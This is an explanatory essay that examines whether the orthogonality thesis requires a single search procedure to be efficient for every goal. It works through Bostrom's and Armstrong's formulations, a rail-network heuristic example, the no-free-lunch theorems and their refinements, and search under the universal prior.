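# Whether one search method can pursue every objective efficiently

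## What is being claimed, and what would "efficient for every objective" mean?

The orthogonality thesis claims that a mind, and an artificial one in particular, could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. In this literature, an agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company or a program. A final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake, not as a step towards another goal. The thesis matters mostly because, if it holds, we can't assume that a clever enough machine would work out what is right and then do it. A machine could then be brilliant and care only about counting grains of sand.

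A common argument for the thesis divides an agent into a general search procedure and an objective, meaning a rule that scores outcomes. Replacing the objective and keeping the search should then produce an equally capable agent with a different goal. But real searches run on finite computers, and much of their speed comes from information about the particular thing they are looking for, so it isn't obvious that the search would stay fast with a new objective.

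### The thesis and its exceptions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He treats intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes, so that "more or less any level of intelligence" could "in principle" go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, not moral insight. He allows some exceptions. A system with very little intelligence might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote he adds that the thesis concerns logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal could still be hard in practice.

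Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, conceding that the thesis "taken literally, is false". He excludes two kinds of goal. The first kind refers to the agent's own intelligence, such as "I want to be much less efficient!" An agent with that goal won't remain capable, and it is hard to see how it became capable to begin with. The second kind is so complex that it cripples the agent, for example because the goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe or because the agent needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is. Armstrong's narrower claim is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's intelligence. He would also have preferred the word "efficiency" to "intelligence", by which he means the ability to solve problems with limited knowledge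 and resources, so the thesis is already about agents with those limits.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, edited with others, gives the thesis in a weak and a strong form. Under the weak form, making paperclips is a tractable goal (an agent with reasonable resources could work out how to do it), so some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient. Its only difficulty is finding actions that lead to many paperclips. The page summarizes this as "Goal-directed agents are as tractable as their goals." Contradictory goals, such as having both an even and an odd number of apples on the same table, therefore don't count against the thesis, and neither do intractable ones, such as steering the output of a cryptographic hash function.

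In the supporting argument on Arbital, hypothetical aliens pay a million dollars in new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble making lots of paperclips. They would ask how many paperclips a given policy yields and how to find a policy that yields many. An agent that wanted paperclips without being paid would face the same two questions.

### The two-part agent

Those two questions call for a world model, which is the agent's internal means of predicting what its actions lead to, and for a search that picks actions. Between them sits the objective. In symbols, the agent picks the policy π that maximises

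Σ P(o | π) · U(o), summed over the possible outcomes o.

Here P is the world model, U is the objective, and the instruction to maximise is the search. U can be replaced without changing the rest, which is why people speak of two parts, the objective and everything else. In an earlier online draft, *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong describes the utility function (another name for U) as "packaged neatly and separately from the intelligence module". For an agent with that design, he says, the thesis is trivially true. He doesn't rely on that design, though, because neural networks, evolved programs and human beings don't have it, and most of his paper argues for the thesis without it. Bostrom comes closer to relying on it when he writes that intelligent search for the best plans "can be performed in the service of any goal".

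Maximising means comparing every policy, but the formula doesn't account for the computation this takes.

In a made-up rail network, every station has ten outgoing lines, every journey is twelve rides long, and no two journeys end at the same station. There are 10^12 possible journeys. A planner has to find the one journey that ends at Ashby, with nothing to guide it. If checking one journey takes a millisecond, checking them all takes about 32 years.

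Now suppose the planner has a heuristic, a quick estimate that determines which options the search tries first. Here the heuristic estimates how many rides separate each station from Ashby, and its estimates are perfect. From the start, the planner lists the ten stations one ride away, looks up the estimate for each, and moves to the one that is eleven rides from Ashby. It repeats this at each station until it reaches Ashby. Listing the onward options from one station counts as one expansion, so the journey takes twelve expansions and 120 lookups. Without the heuristic, the planner might need as many as 111 billion expansions.

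Then the objective changes to reaching Brill. The planner's map of the network is still correct, and its search rule (go where the estimate is lowest) hasn't changed. But the estimate still measures distance to Ashby, so the planner goes there. If Brill could be any of the termini, trying stations in order of their nearness to Ashby is on average no better than any other order, and the expected number of expansions goes back up to more than 50 billion.

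So most of the planner's speed came from the table of estimates, which belongs to neither part of the two-part agent because it summarizes the map and the objective together. Whether the swap leaves the agent "equally intelligent" then depends on whether the table counts as part of its intelligence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) counts heuristics as part of intelligence, alongside knowledge and reasoning, and rejects the thesis for assuming an absolute separation between intelligence in this sense and values. The paper argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive, so evolved intelligence is value-laden. This is evidence about how animals got their minds, but weaker evidence about what a designer could build.

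The example is also contrived, because the position of one station in this network gives no clue to the position of any other. Real stations have coordinates, so a planner can use straight-line distance to get a usable estimate for Ashby, Brill or anywhere else on the map. The same formula is useless if the objective is to find the station with the best food. Whether one search method can pursue every objective efficiently depends largely on how many objectives can share a formula like this one and how many need their own information, like the table of distances to Ashby.

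### Three claims that sound alike

Discussions of orthogonality run together three claims of very different strength.

- **Unlimited agents.** For every goal there is a possible agent, with unlimited time and memory, that pursues it as well as anything could.
- **The per-goal reading.** For every tractable goal there is some bounded agent (one with limited time, memory and data) that pursues it about as well as the goal allows. The agents may differ from goal to goal.
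- **The single-planner reading.** There is one search procedure that is efficient for every tractable goal.

The claim about unbounded agents is the least controversial. Armstrong cites AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which collects whatever reward signal its designer chooses at least as well as any other agent, up to a finite constant. No computer can run AIXI, and its computable relatives need enormous amounts of computing power. According to Arbital, the variant AIXI-tl can only pursue goals that are direct functions of its own sensory data, and giving it a goal such as creating huge diamonds in the world would not be easy. Other unbounded designs do allow a free choice of goal, according to the same page. A participant in the discussion below it grants that unbounded agents are probably orthogonal, but objects that this "doesn't speak to efficiency".

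The objection is right, and the rail network shows why. With unlimited time, blind search finds Brill as surely as it finds Ashby, so one agent can reach every goal, and the per-goal and single-planner readings are equivalent. They differ only when time and memory are limited.

The claim's meaning depends on whether "for every goal" comes before or after "there is an agent". The first order allows a different planner for each goal, while the second requires a single planner for all of them. The single-planner reading implies the per-goal reading, but the reverse doesn't follow, just as every lock having a key doesn't mean that one key opens every lock. In the rail network, the per-goal reading is true because each terminus has a fast planner, the one with the right table. Loading every table into one machine would combine these planners, but it would take on the order of 10^24 entries, more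 than any bounded agent can hold. The single-planner reading therefore needs a limit on the planner's size, because without one the combined machine would trivially satisfy it.

The orthogonality thesis asserts the per-goal reading. Arbital words the claim as "there exists at least one possible agent such that", taken over the whole space of designs, so not every design has to suit every goal. Armstrong's restricted version also concerns which agents can exist. The arguments for the thesis, however, repeatedly rely on the single-planner picture. The example of aliens paying humans to make paperclips is persuasive because the same minds that do everything else turn to paperclips without apparent loss. Armstrong similarly argues that a gun to the head can make a person work at almost anything without changing their ability. These are good reasons to believe the per-goal reading if people are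 single planners of the required kind. If they aren't, these arguments no longer support the per-goal reading, though it could still be true for other reasons.

Armstrong has one argument that directly supports the per-goal reading. He imagines an unlimited, AIXI-like agent with some goal, whose task is to design an AI that could run in our world and would accomplish that goal. If it can succeed, the AI it designs is the bounded agent the thesis requires, even though the designer itself is impossible. Denying the thesis, he says, means holding that for some goal every such attempt must fail, even one by a rich human society with a million years to try. That does sound extreme. But the designer can produce a different agent for each goal, so the argument doesn't support the single-planner reading. It also leaves out the effort of designing the agent. The fast planner for Brill exists, but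 it is of little use to someone who wants to get there if finding its table takes as long as searching the whole network.

The strong form is harder to place. Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), takes it to imply that the length of an agent's code is roughly the length of the code for its intelligence, plus the length of its goal specification, plus a constant. This is the two-part agent again, with a shared core and an interchangeable goal. But the equation doesn't limit running time. A blind search program would satisfy it, since the program is very short and takes any goal, yet would take decades over the trip to Brill. Taylor recognises that resource limits are essential here, because perfect rationality is intractable in a complex environment. Short of extreme intelligence, the thesis therefore has to claim that boundedly rational agents can have any computationally tractable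 goal. Taylor doubts that such agents divide neatly into separate parts for values and beliefs. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) goes further and denies that intelligence is "a neutral engine" that can be attached to any payload, while conceding that a genius paperclip maximiser is logically possible. Its objection concerns what survives training, competition and self-modification. Someone who holds only the per-goal reading can accept a good part of both criticisms.

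### Efficient compared with what?

The sensible way to judge whether a method is "efficient for every objective" is to compare it, on each goal, with the best agent available for that goal. The phrase can't mean that every goal takes the same effort, since both sides of this debate accept that some goals take more than others. Proving a deep theorem, for example, takes longer than boiling an egg.

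*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a definition of this type. Its agent takes the goal as an input, and its competence is described by a failure rate δ and a maximum goal depth n, which limits how complex the goals may be. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of an optimal agent. This standard doesn't penalize the agent for goals that are hard even for an optimal agent. With δ at 0.1, it must reach 36% on a goal where the optimum is 40%, but only 0.9% where the optimum is 1%. The same agent must meet the standard for every goal, so this is a single-planner test.

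That yardstick measures success but leaves out the resources used for thinking. A bounded agent should be compared with the best agent that has the same time, memory and data. Equivalently, a planner is efficient for every objective if, for some modest factor c, it needs at most c times the resources of the best specialist on every tractable goal. The planner with the Ashby table has a factor of 1 for Ashby and about four billion for Brill.

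For any goal, there is a trivial specialist with the best plan already written into it, and no general planner could match its efficiency. Armstrong's definition of an AI, which requires success "in varied and general situations", excludes such specialists, since a memorised journey fails if one line on the route closes. Another remedy is to count the work that went into building the specialist's table. This comparison is much more favourable to general planners, because a planner that has to build a table for Brill from nothing may do no more work than the specialist's maker did. Whether to count that work depends on whether someone has already done it.

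Participants in the Arbital discussion of orthogonality suggest different limits on how much efficiency an agent could lose because of its goal. One proposes that orthogonality is true if a paperclip maximiser could be 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equivalent resources. Another wants the ratio to approach 100% as systems grow more sophisticated, partly because it is easy to argue sloppily that an approach is 10% as effective when it is really 0.0001% as effective. The same participant gives a toy calculation in which two projects race each other and their productivity varies at random by a typical factor of two. A project with a 5% handicap still has about a 48% chance of winning, so a loss of that size is regrettable but not much more, whereas a project at a disadvantage of four billion to one would have no chance.

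## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove?

In the rail network, the table that made the trip to Ashby quick was useless for the trip to Brill, and no other fixed order of stations would have done better on average. The no-free-lunch theorems are more general results like this one. Roughly, if every possible objective is equally likely, and a search can learn about the objective only by trying options and seeing their scores, then all search methods do equally well on average. People often cite the theorems as proof that general-purpose search, or even general intelligence, is impossible, so the assumptions deserve a close look.

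### The theorem and why it holds

The best-known version is in Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). They assume a finite set of options and a finite set of possible scores. An objective gives each option one score, so N options and S possible scores allow S^N objectives. Ten options and ten scores allow ten billion. Finiteness is a minor restriction in practice, because a computer stores each number in 32 or 64 bits.

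In the no-free-lunch theorems, a search method is a rule that picks an untried option based on the options tried so far and their scores. The rule may involve chance. This is called black-box search, and it includes hill climbing (moving to whichever neighbouring option scores best), simulated annealing (similar, but sometimes accepting a worse option) and evolutionary algorithms (keeping good options and varying them at random). The only effort counted is the number of different options tried. Performance can be any measure that depends only on the scores obtained, such as the best score after a hundred tries.

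The theorem is that for any two search methods a₁ and a₂, and any number of tries m,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), summed over all possible objectives f.

Here d is a particular sequence of m scores, and P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that method a obtains that sequence on objective f. If neither method involves chance, this probability is always 0 or 1, and each side counts the objectives on which its method obtains d. Since the two sides are equal for every d, the two methods also perform equally well, averaged over all objectives, on any measure calculated from d.

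The proof is short when neither method involves chance. It counts the objectives on which a method's first three scores are, for example, 3, 7 and 7. The method always tries the same option first, since it has no information yet, and that option must score 3. Given a 3, the method's rule determines the second option, which must score 7, and then the third, which must also score 7. The sequence therefore fixes the scores of three options and leaves the other N − 3 free, so S^(N−3) objectives produce it. For m tries the number is S^(N−m). Another method may try different options, but the sequence fixes just as many scores, so the count is the same. A method that involves chance amounts to drawing one of these deterministic methods at random, so the result holds for it too.

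The theorems hold because, over all possible objectives, the scores seen so far give no information about the scores still to come. Averaged over all objectives, hill climbing, hill descending and random search perform equally well, even though someone looking for the highest score would expect hill climbing to do best and random search worst. A method that beats random search on some objectives must therefore do worse, on average, on the rest.

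Two search methods with equal average performance can still differ in how badly each loses to the other. For a problem with three options and three possible scores, Wolpert and Macready construct two methods such that one beats the other by two points on some objective and never loses to it by two points on any. Smaller losses on other objectives offset that win. Someone who mainly wants to avoid very bad defeats could therefore reasonably prefer one method to the other, even under the theorem's own assumptions.

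Another no-free-lunch result keeps the objective fixed and averages over search methods instead. Suppose someone runs two methods on the same objective for a while, then continues with whichever has done better. Averaged over all the methods that could have produced those two records, this is no better than continuing with the one that has done worse. So a good record on an objective doesn't justify sticking with a method unless one also knows something about the method and how it relates to the objective.

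### Sixteen objectives

A small example has four options, each scored 0 or 1, which gives sixteen possible objectives. One search tries the options in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and another in the order 4, 3, 2, 1. Each stops when it finds an option scored 1, or after four tries if there isn't one. The table groups the objectives by how many options score 1 and gives each search's total number of tries.

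| Options scoring 1 | Objectives | Total tries, order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Total tries, order 4, 3, 2, 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 | 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 10 | 3 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 10 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 16 | 30 | 30 | 1.875 |

The two searches can differ a lot on a single objective. If only option 1 scores 1, the first search needs one try and the second needs four. But another objective always offsets the difference, so each search needs 30 tries in total across all the objectives.

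Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, checked all 24 possible orders against all sixteen objectives, and every order needed 30 tries in total. (Sroka's searches look for a 0 rather than a 1, which doesn't change the total.) When the only scores are 0 and 1, a method has nothing to adapt to, because every result before the search succeeds is the same. With more scores, a method can react to what it finds, but the theorem shows that this doesn't help either.

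### Needles in haystacks

The second row of the table is the needle-in-a-haystack case: one option scores 1 and all the others score 0, so a failed try gives no hint about where to look next. If the needle is equally likely to be anywhere, the average is 2.5 tries, whatever the order. More generally, for N options of which n are best, Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, give the expected number of tries needed to find one of the best as

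(N + 1) / (n + 1).

The formula follows from lining up the options in the order in which the search would try them. The n best options divide the other N − n into n + 1 stretches, some of them possibly empty. Since the best options are equally likely to be anywhere in the line, all the stretches have the same expected length, (N − n)/(n + 1). The search has to get through the first stretch and then make one more try, so it makes (N − n)/(n + 1) + 1 = (N + 1)/(n + 1) tries on average.

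The formula gives about 500,000 tries to find one needle among a million options. Finding the trip to Ashby with no heuristic is a needle problem with 10^12 options. At a millisecond per journey, it should take about 16 years on average, half the time needed to check every journey.

Blind search can still be practical. If 10,000 of a million options are good enough, finding one takes about 100 tries on average, and the same is true of a billion options if one in a hundred is good enough. Black-box search is slow on needle-in-a-haystack objectives because successes are rare and failures are uninformative. An agent that can settle for a fairly common kind of success may not need a clever search method.

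### Which sets of objectives the result covers

Nobody needs to pursue all S^N objectives, but the equality also holds for some smaller sets. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that all black-box methods perform equally, averaged over a set of equally likely objectives, if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This result is now called the sharpened theorem. A set is closed under permutation if, for each objective in it, it also contains every objective made by reassigning the same scores among the options.

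The four needle objectives in the example are closed under permutation, because moving the needle gives another of the four. Igel and Toussaint give a case that isn't closed by adding a fifth objective, which scores options 1 and 2 as 1 and the others as 0. The set doesn't include the reshufflings of this objective, such as the one that scores options 1 and 3 as 1. On these five objectives, the order 1, 2, 3, 4 needs 11 tries in total and the reverse order needs 13, so the first order is now better.

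For each objective in a closed set, the set also contains every other way of assigning the same scores to the options, and all these assignments, including the original, are equally likely. So whatever options a search has already tried, the remaining scores are in random order among the remaining options, and it makes no difference which one it tries next. Each row of the table contains every arrangement of one collection of scores, and every closed set of these objectives is made up of whole rows.

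The five rows can be combined into 31 non-empty closed sets, out of 65,535 non-empty sets of objectives, or about one in 2,100. The proportion falls rapidly as the problem grows. Igel and Toussaint prove a general formula in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, which gives 511 closed sets out of roughly 10^77 for eight options scored 0 or 1.

That count offers limited reassurance, because nobody picks a set of objectives at random, and the sets that matter in practice could be among the rare closed ones. Igel and Toussaint raise this worry. Their answer is that in most real problems, some options are usually neighbours and others aren't. Neighbours might be adjacent settings of a dial, or two delivery routes that differ in a single stop. Either of two common limits on how scores vary between neighbours is enough to keep a set from being closed.

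One is a limit on steepness, under which neighbouring options can never differ by the full range of scores. Reshuffling an objective that covers the full range can put its highest and lowest scores on neighbouring options. The new objective breaks the limit, so it isn't in the set, and the set isn't closed under reshuffling.

A search could exploit such a limit. For example, a dial might have 1,000 settings and scores from 0 to 100, with each step changing the score by at most 1. If a setting in the middle of the dial scores 40, any setting that scores 100 must be at least 60 steps away, so one try rules out 119 settings.

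The other is a limit on the number of local optima, meaning options that score better than all their neighbours. For example, if the options are rows of 20 switches, and two rows are neighbours when they differ in one switch, an objective could score 1 when an even number of switches are on and 0 otherwise. Half of all the rows, 524,288, are then local optima, which is the most there can be. If a set contains only objectives with fewer local optima than the maximum, some reshuffling of its members' scores is missing, so again the set isn't closed.

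These conditions are very mild, but their consequence is weak. When closure fails, some search method is better than another by some measure of performance, but the advantage may be tiny, and the better method may be one nobody has thought of. Igel and Toussaint call this advantage a "free appetizer" rather than a free lunch.

### When some objectives are likelier than others

The sharpened theorem still assumes that all the objectives in the set are equally likely. Igel and Toussaint's 2004 paper removes this assumption, showing that all black-box methods perform equally if and only if any two objectives that are reshufflings of each other have the same probability. In the table, the probability must be even within each row, but the rows can have any weights. For example, being 90% sure that exactly one of the four options scores 1 would not help someone decide where to look, but knowing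 that the 1 is more likely to be on option 3 would.

To prove the "only if" half, suppose that an objective f is more likely than its reshuffling g. One search goes through all the options in a fixed order, and a second goes through them in the correspondingly reshuffled order, so that it gets from g exactly the scores that the first gets from f. Count a search as successful only if it obtains exactly that sequence of scores. The first search then succeeds with the probability of f and the second with the probability of g, so the first is more likely to succeed.

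Igel and Toussaint show that a randomly chosen probability distribution over objectives satisfies the condition for exact equality with probability zero, so nearly every distribution favours some search methods over others. Wolpert and Macready point out that the equality returns if one averages over all possible distributions instead of over all objectives. The two results are consistent because knowing that a distribution favours some methods doesn't identify which ones, just as knowing that nearly every coin is slightly biased doesn't help anyone decide whether to bet on heads.

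So the mere fact that real objectives have some structure isn't a reason to prefer any particular search method. One needs to know what the structure is, and the method has to make use of it. Wolpert and Macready express this by writing the probability that method a obtains the scores d as

Σ P(d | f, m, a) · P(f), summed over all objectives f,

where P(f) is the probability of facing objective f. A method does well to the extent that the objectives on which it gets good scores are the ones with high probability. In their terms, it has to be aligned with the distribution. They suggest that years of research on the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities) have produced methods aligned with the particular maps that researchers care about. Other researchers have looked for a form of structure general enough to favour one method almost everywhere.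 Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result Does Not Hold*, shows for instance that the equality fails under a universal prior, which gives more weight to whatever a shorter computer program can generate.

Despite its title, Sroka's paper doesn't contain a counterexample to any of this. Besides the full set of sixteen objectives, it builds two test sets from sums and differences of them, and concludes that such changes can make the theorem fail even in closed sets. In one of its examples, the objective has scores 1, 0, 1, 1 and the search has to find the 0. Trying the positions in the order 1, 3, 4, 2 takes four tries. Sroka reports that the same order takes only three tries on the sum of 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0, 1. But that sum is also 1, 0, 1, 1, so it must also take four. Adding the order's tries on the two parts, one and two, gives three.

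The paper's main statistical test can't show that any search order is better than another, because it compares the average performance on one test set with the average on another. Differences between orders on the new sets wouldn't be surprising anyway, since Sroka chose the objectives by hand and included some of them twice, which in effect makes those objectives more likely than their reshufflings.

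### Infinitely many options

The original theorem concerns finite sets, and there has been some dispute about whether it extends to infinite ones, such as all the real numbers between 0 and 1. Auger and Teytaud, in *Continuous lunches are free plus the design of optimal optimization algorithms*, conclude that it doesn't extend to continuous sets of options. The natural extension also fails for infinite sets whose options can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, although their earlier *Continuous lunches are free!* proves that all searches still perform equally well on these sets under some non-trivial distributions of objectives.

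Vose (2015), in *Continuous Lunches Are Not Free*, replies that he and two colleagues had already proved the theorem for sets of any size. He traces the disagreement to Auger and Teytaud's assumption that objectives are measurable. Roughly, a function is measurable if it is regular enough that the probability of its score falling in a given range is defined. Vose proves that if a set of measurable objectives on the interval from 0 to 1 is closed under permutation, each objective in the set gives the same score to almost every point. This is because permuting the points can make any other measurable objective non-measurable.

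The two sides therefore agree about the mathematics more than their papers' titles suggest. Vose regards measurability as an artificial restriction, but someone choosing a search method seems to have little reason to agree. The objectives anyone would optimise are measurable, and for these the condition for equality holds only in trivial cases. However, a program on a digital computer has finitely many options, so the finite theorems apply directly to general-purpose search on real machines, despite the continuous results.

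### Learning from examples

*The Supervised Learning No-Free-Lunch Theorems* (Wolpert, 2002) reviews a parallel set of theorems about supervised learning, in which a program gets examples with the correct answers and has to predict the answers for new cases. The basic result is that if every possible assignment of answers is equally likely, all learning methods have the same expected error on cases that weren't among the examples.

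The sixteen objectives also illustrate this if we treat the four options as cases and their scores as the right answers. A learner knows the answers for cases 1, 2 and 3 and must predict the answer for case 4. Whatever the first three answers are, exactly two of the sixteen objectives agree with them, one with a 0 for case 4 and one with a 1. Even if the first three answers are all 1, a learner that guesses 1 is right half the time, and so is a learner that guesses 0. Either learner could justify its guess only by assuming that some objectives are more likely than others.

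Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that a single bias towards compressible patterns would be enough for all the interesting subjects. They dispute the conclusion, which people often draw from the theorem, that every successful learner needs knowledge of its particular subject. Their argument doesn't contradict the theorem, because a bias towards compressible patterns drops the theorem's assumption that all assignments are equally likely.

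### What the theorems leave out

The theorems count only tries, and Wolpert and Macready state that measures such as clock time are outside their scope. Two methods might search for a single target among a million options, one computing for a second before each try and the other for a millisecond. The theorems treat them as equal because each needs about 500,000 tries on average, but the first would take almost six days and the second a little over eight minutes. If all objectives were equally likely and time mattered, the best method would be the one that computes least.

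Because the theorem counts each option only once, it also leaves out the resources a search uses to repeat options or avoid repeating them. Whitley and Watson point out in *Complexity Theory and the No Free Lunch Theorem* that a search that concentrates on one region is more likely to return to options it has already tried. Unless it uses memory to keep a record of them, it wastes tries that the theorem doesn't count. Time, memory and repeated tries all use up a bounded agent's resources, so methods that are equal under the theorem aren't necessarily equally efficient for that agent.

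More importantly, the theorems leave out any knowledge of how the objective is defined. A black-box search method learns about the objective only from the scores of the options it tries. Suppose the objective is to find the whole number between 1 and 1,000,000 whose square is 1,522,756. A black-box method has to try about 500,000 numbers on average, because a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one. A searcher that knows the definition can take the square root and get 1,234. The objective, options and scores are the same for both searchers, but the second knows how the objective is defined, as an agent with a goal of its own normally does.

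Whitley and Watson explain the weakness of blind search with an argument by the computer scientist Joe Culberson, in which an adversary scores each option the searcher tries. If every objective is possible, the adversary can make up each score on the spot without contradicting earlier ones, so the searcher learns nothing about the untried options. An adversary who has announced the objective's definition in advance can't make up the scores.

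Many ordinary methods use the objective's definition, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Wolpert and Macready give the example of branch and bound, which scores partial solutions. In the travelling salesman problem, if the first five legs of a trip are already longer than the best complete trip found so far, the method discards every trip that begins with those legs without trying any of them. It can do this because it uses the fact that the total is a sum of distances, which are never negative. A method that uses such knowledge can still handle more than one objective. Whitley and Watson note that a travelling salesman program can exploit what all such problems have in common and work for any list of cities.

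## Does a structured world restore an advantage to general search?

The usual reply to the no-free-lunch theorems is that objectives are not equally likely in practice. Almost all of the S^N possible objectives are patternless tables of scores, which few people want to optimise. If real objectives have patterns, a search designed for patterns should beat one that isn't. But this reply is empty until someone specifies the patterns. The most ambitious specification is the universal prior, which assumes only that some computer program generated the objective.

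### Weighting objectives by their shortest program

The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff. According to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), he asked in 1964 how likely a universal computer is to print a particular string when it runs random programs. Someone who writes programs by flipping a coin for each bit has a 2^−20 chance, or about one in a million, of writing any particular 20-bit program, and a 2^−100 chance of writing any particular 100-bit program. So most of the probability goes to strings that short programs can print.

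Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, apply this to search. They give each objective f the probability

P(f) = c · 2^(−K(f)).

K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints all of f's scores when given the list of options and the possible scores. The constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1.

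Suppose there are a million options, each scored 0 or 1, and objectives with shorter descriptions are more probable. An objective that scores the even-numbered options 1 and the rest 0 might need a 50-bit program, which gives it a probability of around 2^−50. A patternless objective has no description much shorter than its table of a million scores, so its probability is around 2^−1,000,000. If all objectives were equally likely, both would have a probability of exactly 2^−1,000,000. Patterned objectives are rare because there are few short programs. Fewer than one in a million of these tables can be shortened by 21 bits or more.

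Everitt and colleagues argue that if an unknown program generated the objective, it is more natural to spread one's belief evenly over programs than over tables of scores. They also like that the resulting universal prior favours regularity without favouring any particular kind, whereas a search designed for smooth objectives does badly on regular but jagged ones.

### The gain for search

Under this prior, some search methods beat others. To prove this, Everitt and colleagues compare two needle-in-a-haystack objectives on N options. If the needle is the first option, a program whose length doesn't depend on N can describe the objective. But there are N possible needles and at most N/2 programs of up to log₂N − 1 bits, so at least one needle needs a longer program than that. With 10^12 options, that is nearly 39 bits. Once N is large enough, the two objectives have different probabilities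 although each is a reshuffling of the other, which breaks the equality between methods. Everitt and colleagues also show that methods differ in the number of tries they need to find the best option, which is what a searcher usually cares about.

Even the best method gains disappointingly little. Everitt and colleagues prove that the expected number of tries still grows in proportion to N, and give two arguments for this.

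For any search method that a computer can run, a program can simulate the method on every possible objective and print one on which the method finds the best option last. This program consists of the method plus a fixed routine, so its length doesn't depend on N, the number of options. The prior therefore gives that objective a probability that doesn't shrink as N grows. The method needs all N tries on that objective, so its expected number of tries is at least that fixed probability times N.

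The paper warns against reading too much into this, since a method 100 bits long gets a constant of about 2^−100. For the 10^12 journeys in the rail network, the guaranteed minimum is then about 10^−18 tries, which is no constraint. The constant matters more in planning problems, where options multiply quickly. A row of 200 switches has 2^200 settings, so the minimum is 2^100, or about 10^30, tries. But that average comes entirely from a one-in-2^100 chance of an extremely long search, so a method could have it and still succeed quickly every time anyone ran it. The worst objective is also simple only in the sense that its program is short. The program has to simulate the method on all S^N objectives before it prints anything, and the universal prior doesn't penalize running time.

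The other argument doesn't have this weakness, and it covers every search strategy, including ones no computer could run. A needle objective can be described with a fixed number of bits to identify it as a needle, plus about log₂N bits to give the needle's location. Each needle therefore has a probability of roughly some constant divided by N. There are N of them, so their combined probability is a fixed share of the total however large N becomes. Within that share the needle can be anywhere, so any search needs (N + 1)/2 tries on average, as the formula from the previous section implies.

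If it took 20 bits to say "one option scores 1 and the rest score 0", needles would have a little under a millionth of the total probability. With 10^12 options, every method would then need more than 400,000 tries on average. The needles' true share depends on the programming language and may be far smaller, and Everitt and colleagues stress that methods could still differ a lot in the fraction of options they have to try. A prior that also penalised slow programs wouldn't remove the problem, because a needle objective is quick to compute as well as short to describe. Since an objective with a simple description can still be hard to search, they conclude that another measure of how hard an objective is to optimise is needed.

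### Why prediction does better

The same prior gives much stronger guarantees for prediction. Solomonoff induction, which uses this prior, predicts the next symbol in a sequence by combining the predictions of all programs, giving shorter programs more weight. After each symbol, it raises the weight of the programs that predicted that symbol well.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, sets out the guarantee for mixtures of this kind. Error is measured by log loss, which is −log₂p bits when a predictor gave probability p to what happened. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 50% and about 0.015 bits for 99%. If a rival predictor has weight w in the mixture, the mixture's total loss exceeds the rival's by at most log₂(1/w) bits, on any sequence of any length. This holds because the mixture's probability for the data is a sum that includes w times the rival's probability, so it can't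 be lower than that.

A rival predictor with weight 2^−100 can therefore beat the mixture by at most 100 bits in total, or a ten-thousandth of a bit per prediction over a million predictions. In search, the weight instead multiplies search effort that grows with the number of options, so the result has no fixed bound.

A needle objective, which scores one option 1 and all the others 0, shows why accurate prediction doesn't guarantee efficient search. Suppose there are a million options. A predictor that hears the scores in order and always guesses 0 makes one mistake. A searcher who wants the option that scores 1 needs about 500,000 tries on average, even with the same model, because correctly predicting the other 999,999 scores doesn't help find it. Everitt and colleagues add that a predictor sees every outcome whatever it predicted, while a searcher sees only the scores of the options it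 tries. The searcher must choose between options that would teach it something and options that look good now, and a finite set leaves it less time to benefit from what it learns.

Learning from a fixed set of examples falls in between. Lattimore and Hutter prove that some method beats guessing under the universal prior, but call the result "extremely weak". Better results need well-chosen examples. In their illustration, the cases are the sixteen four-digit strings of 0s and 1s, and the right answer is the first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight strings, from 0000 to 0111, sees the answer 0 every time. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong on all eight remaining strings. If coin flips decide which strings the learner sees, it will very probably find the right rule. An agent in the world often gets a lopsided set like the first eight strings, because what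 it sees depends on where it has been.

### Simplicity in data and in neural networks

The universal prior is an idealisation, and whether real problems and learning programs resemble it has to be tested. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that both do. They used trained neural networks to compress the correct answers in collections of photographs and tables, and saved far more space than would be possible if the answers were random.

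Next they took tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained image-recognition networks on the images. These networks are designed for pictures in which neighbouring pixels are related, which is not the case here, but they still performed well. A bound based on how far the trained network can be compressed accounted for most of that performance.

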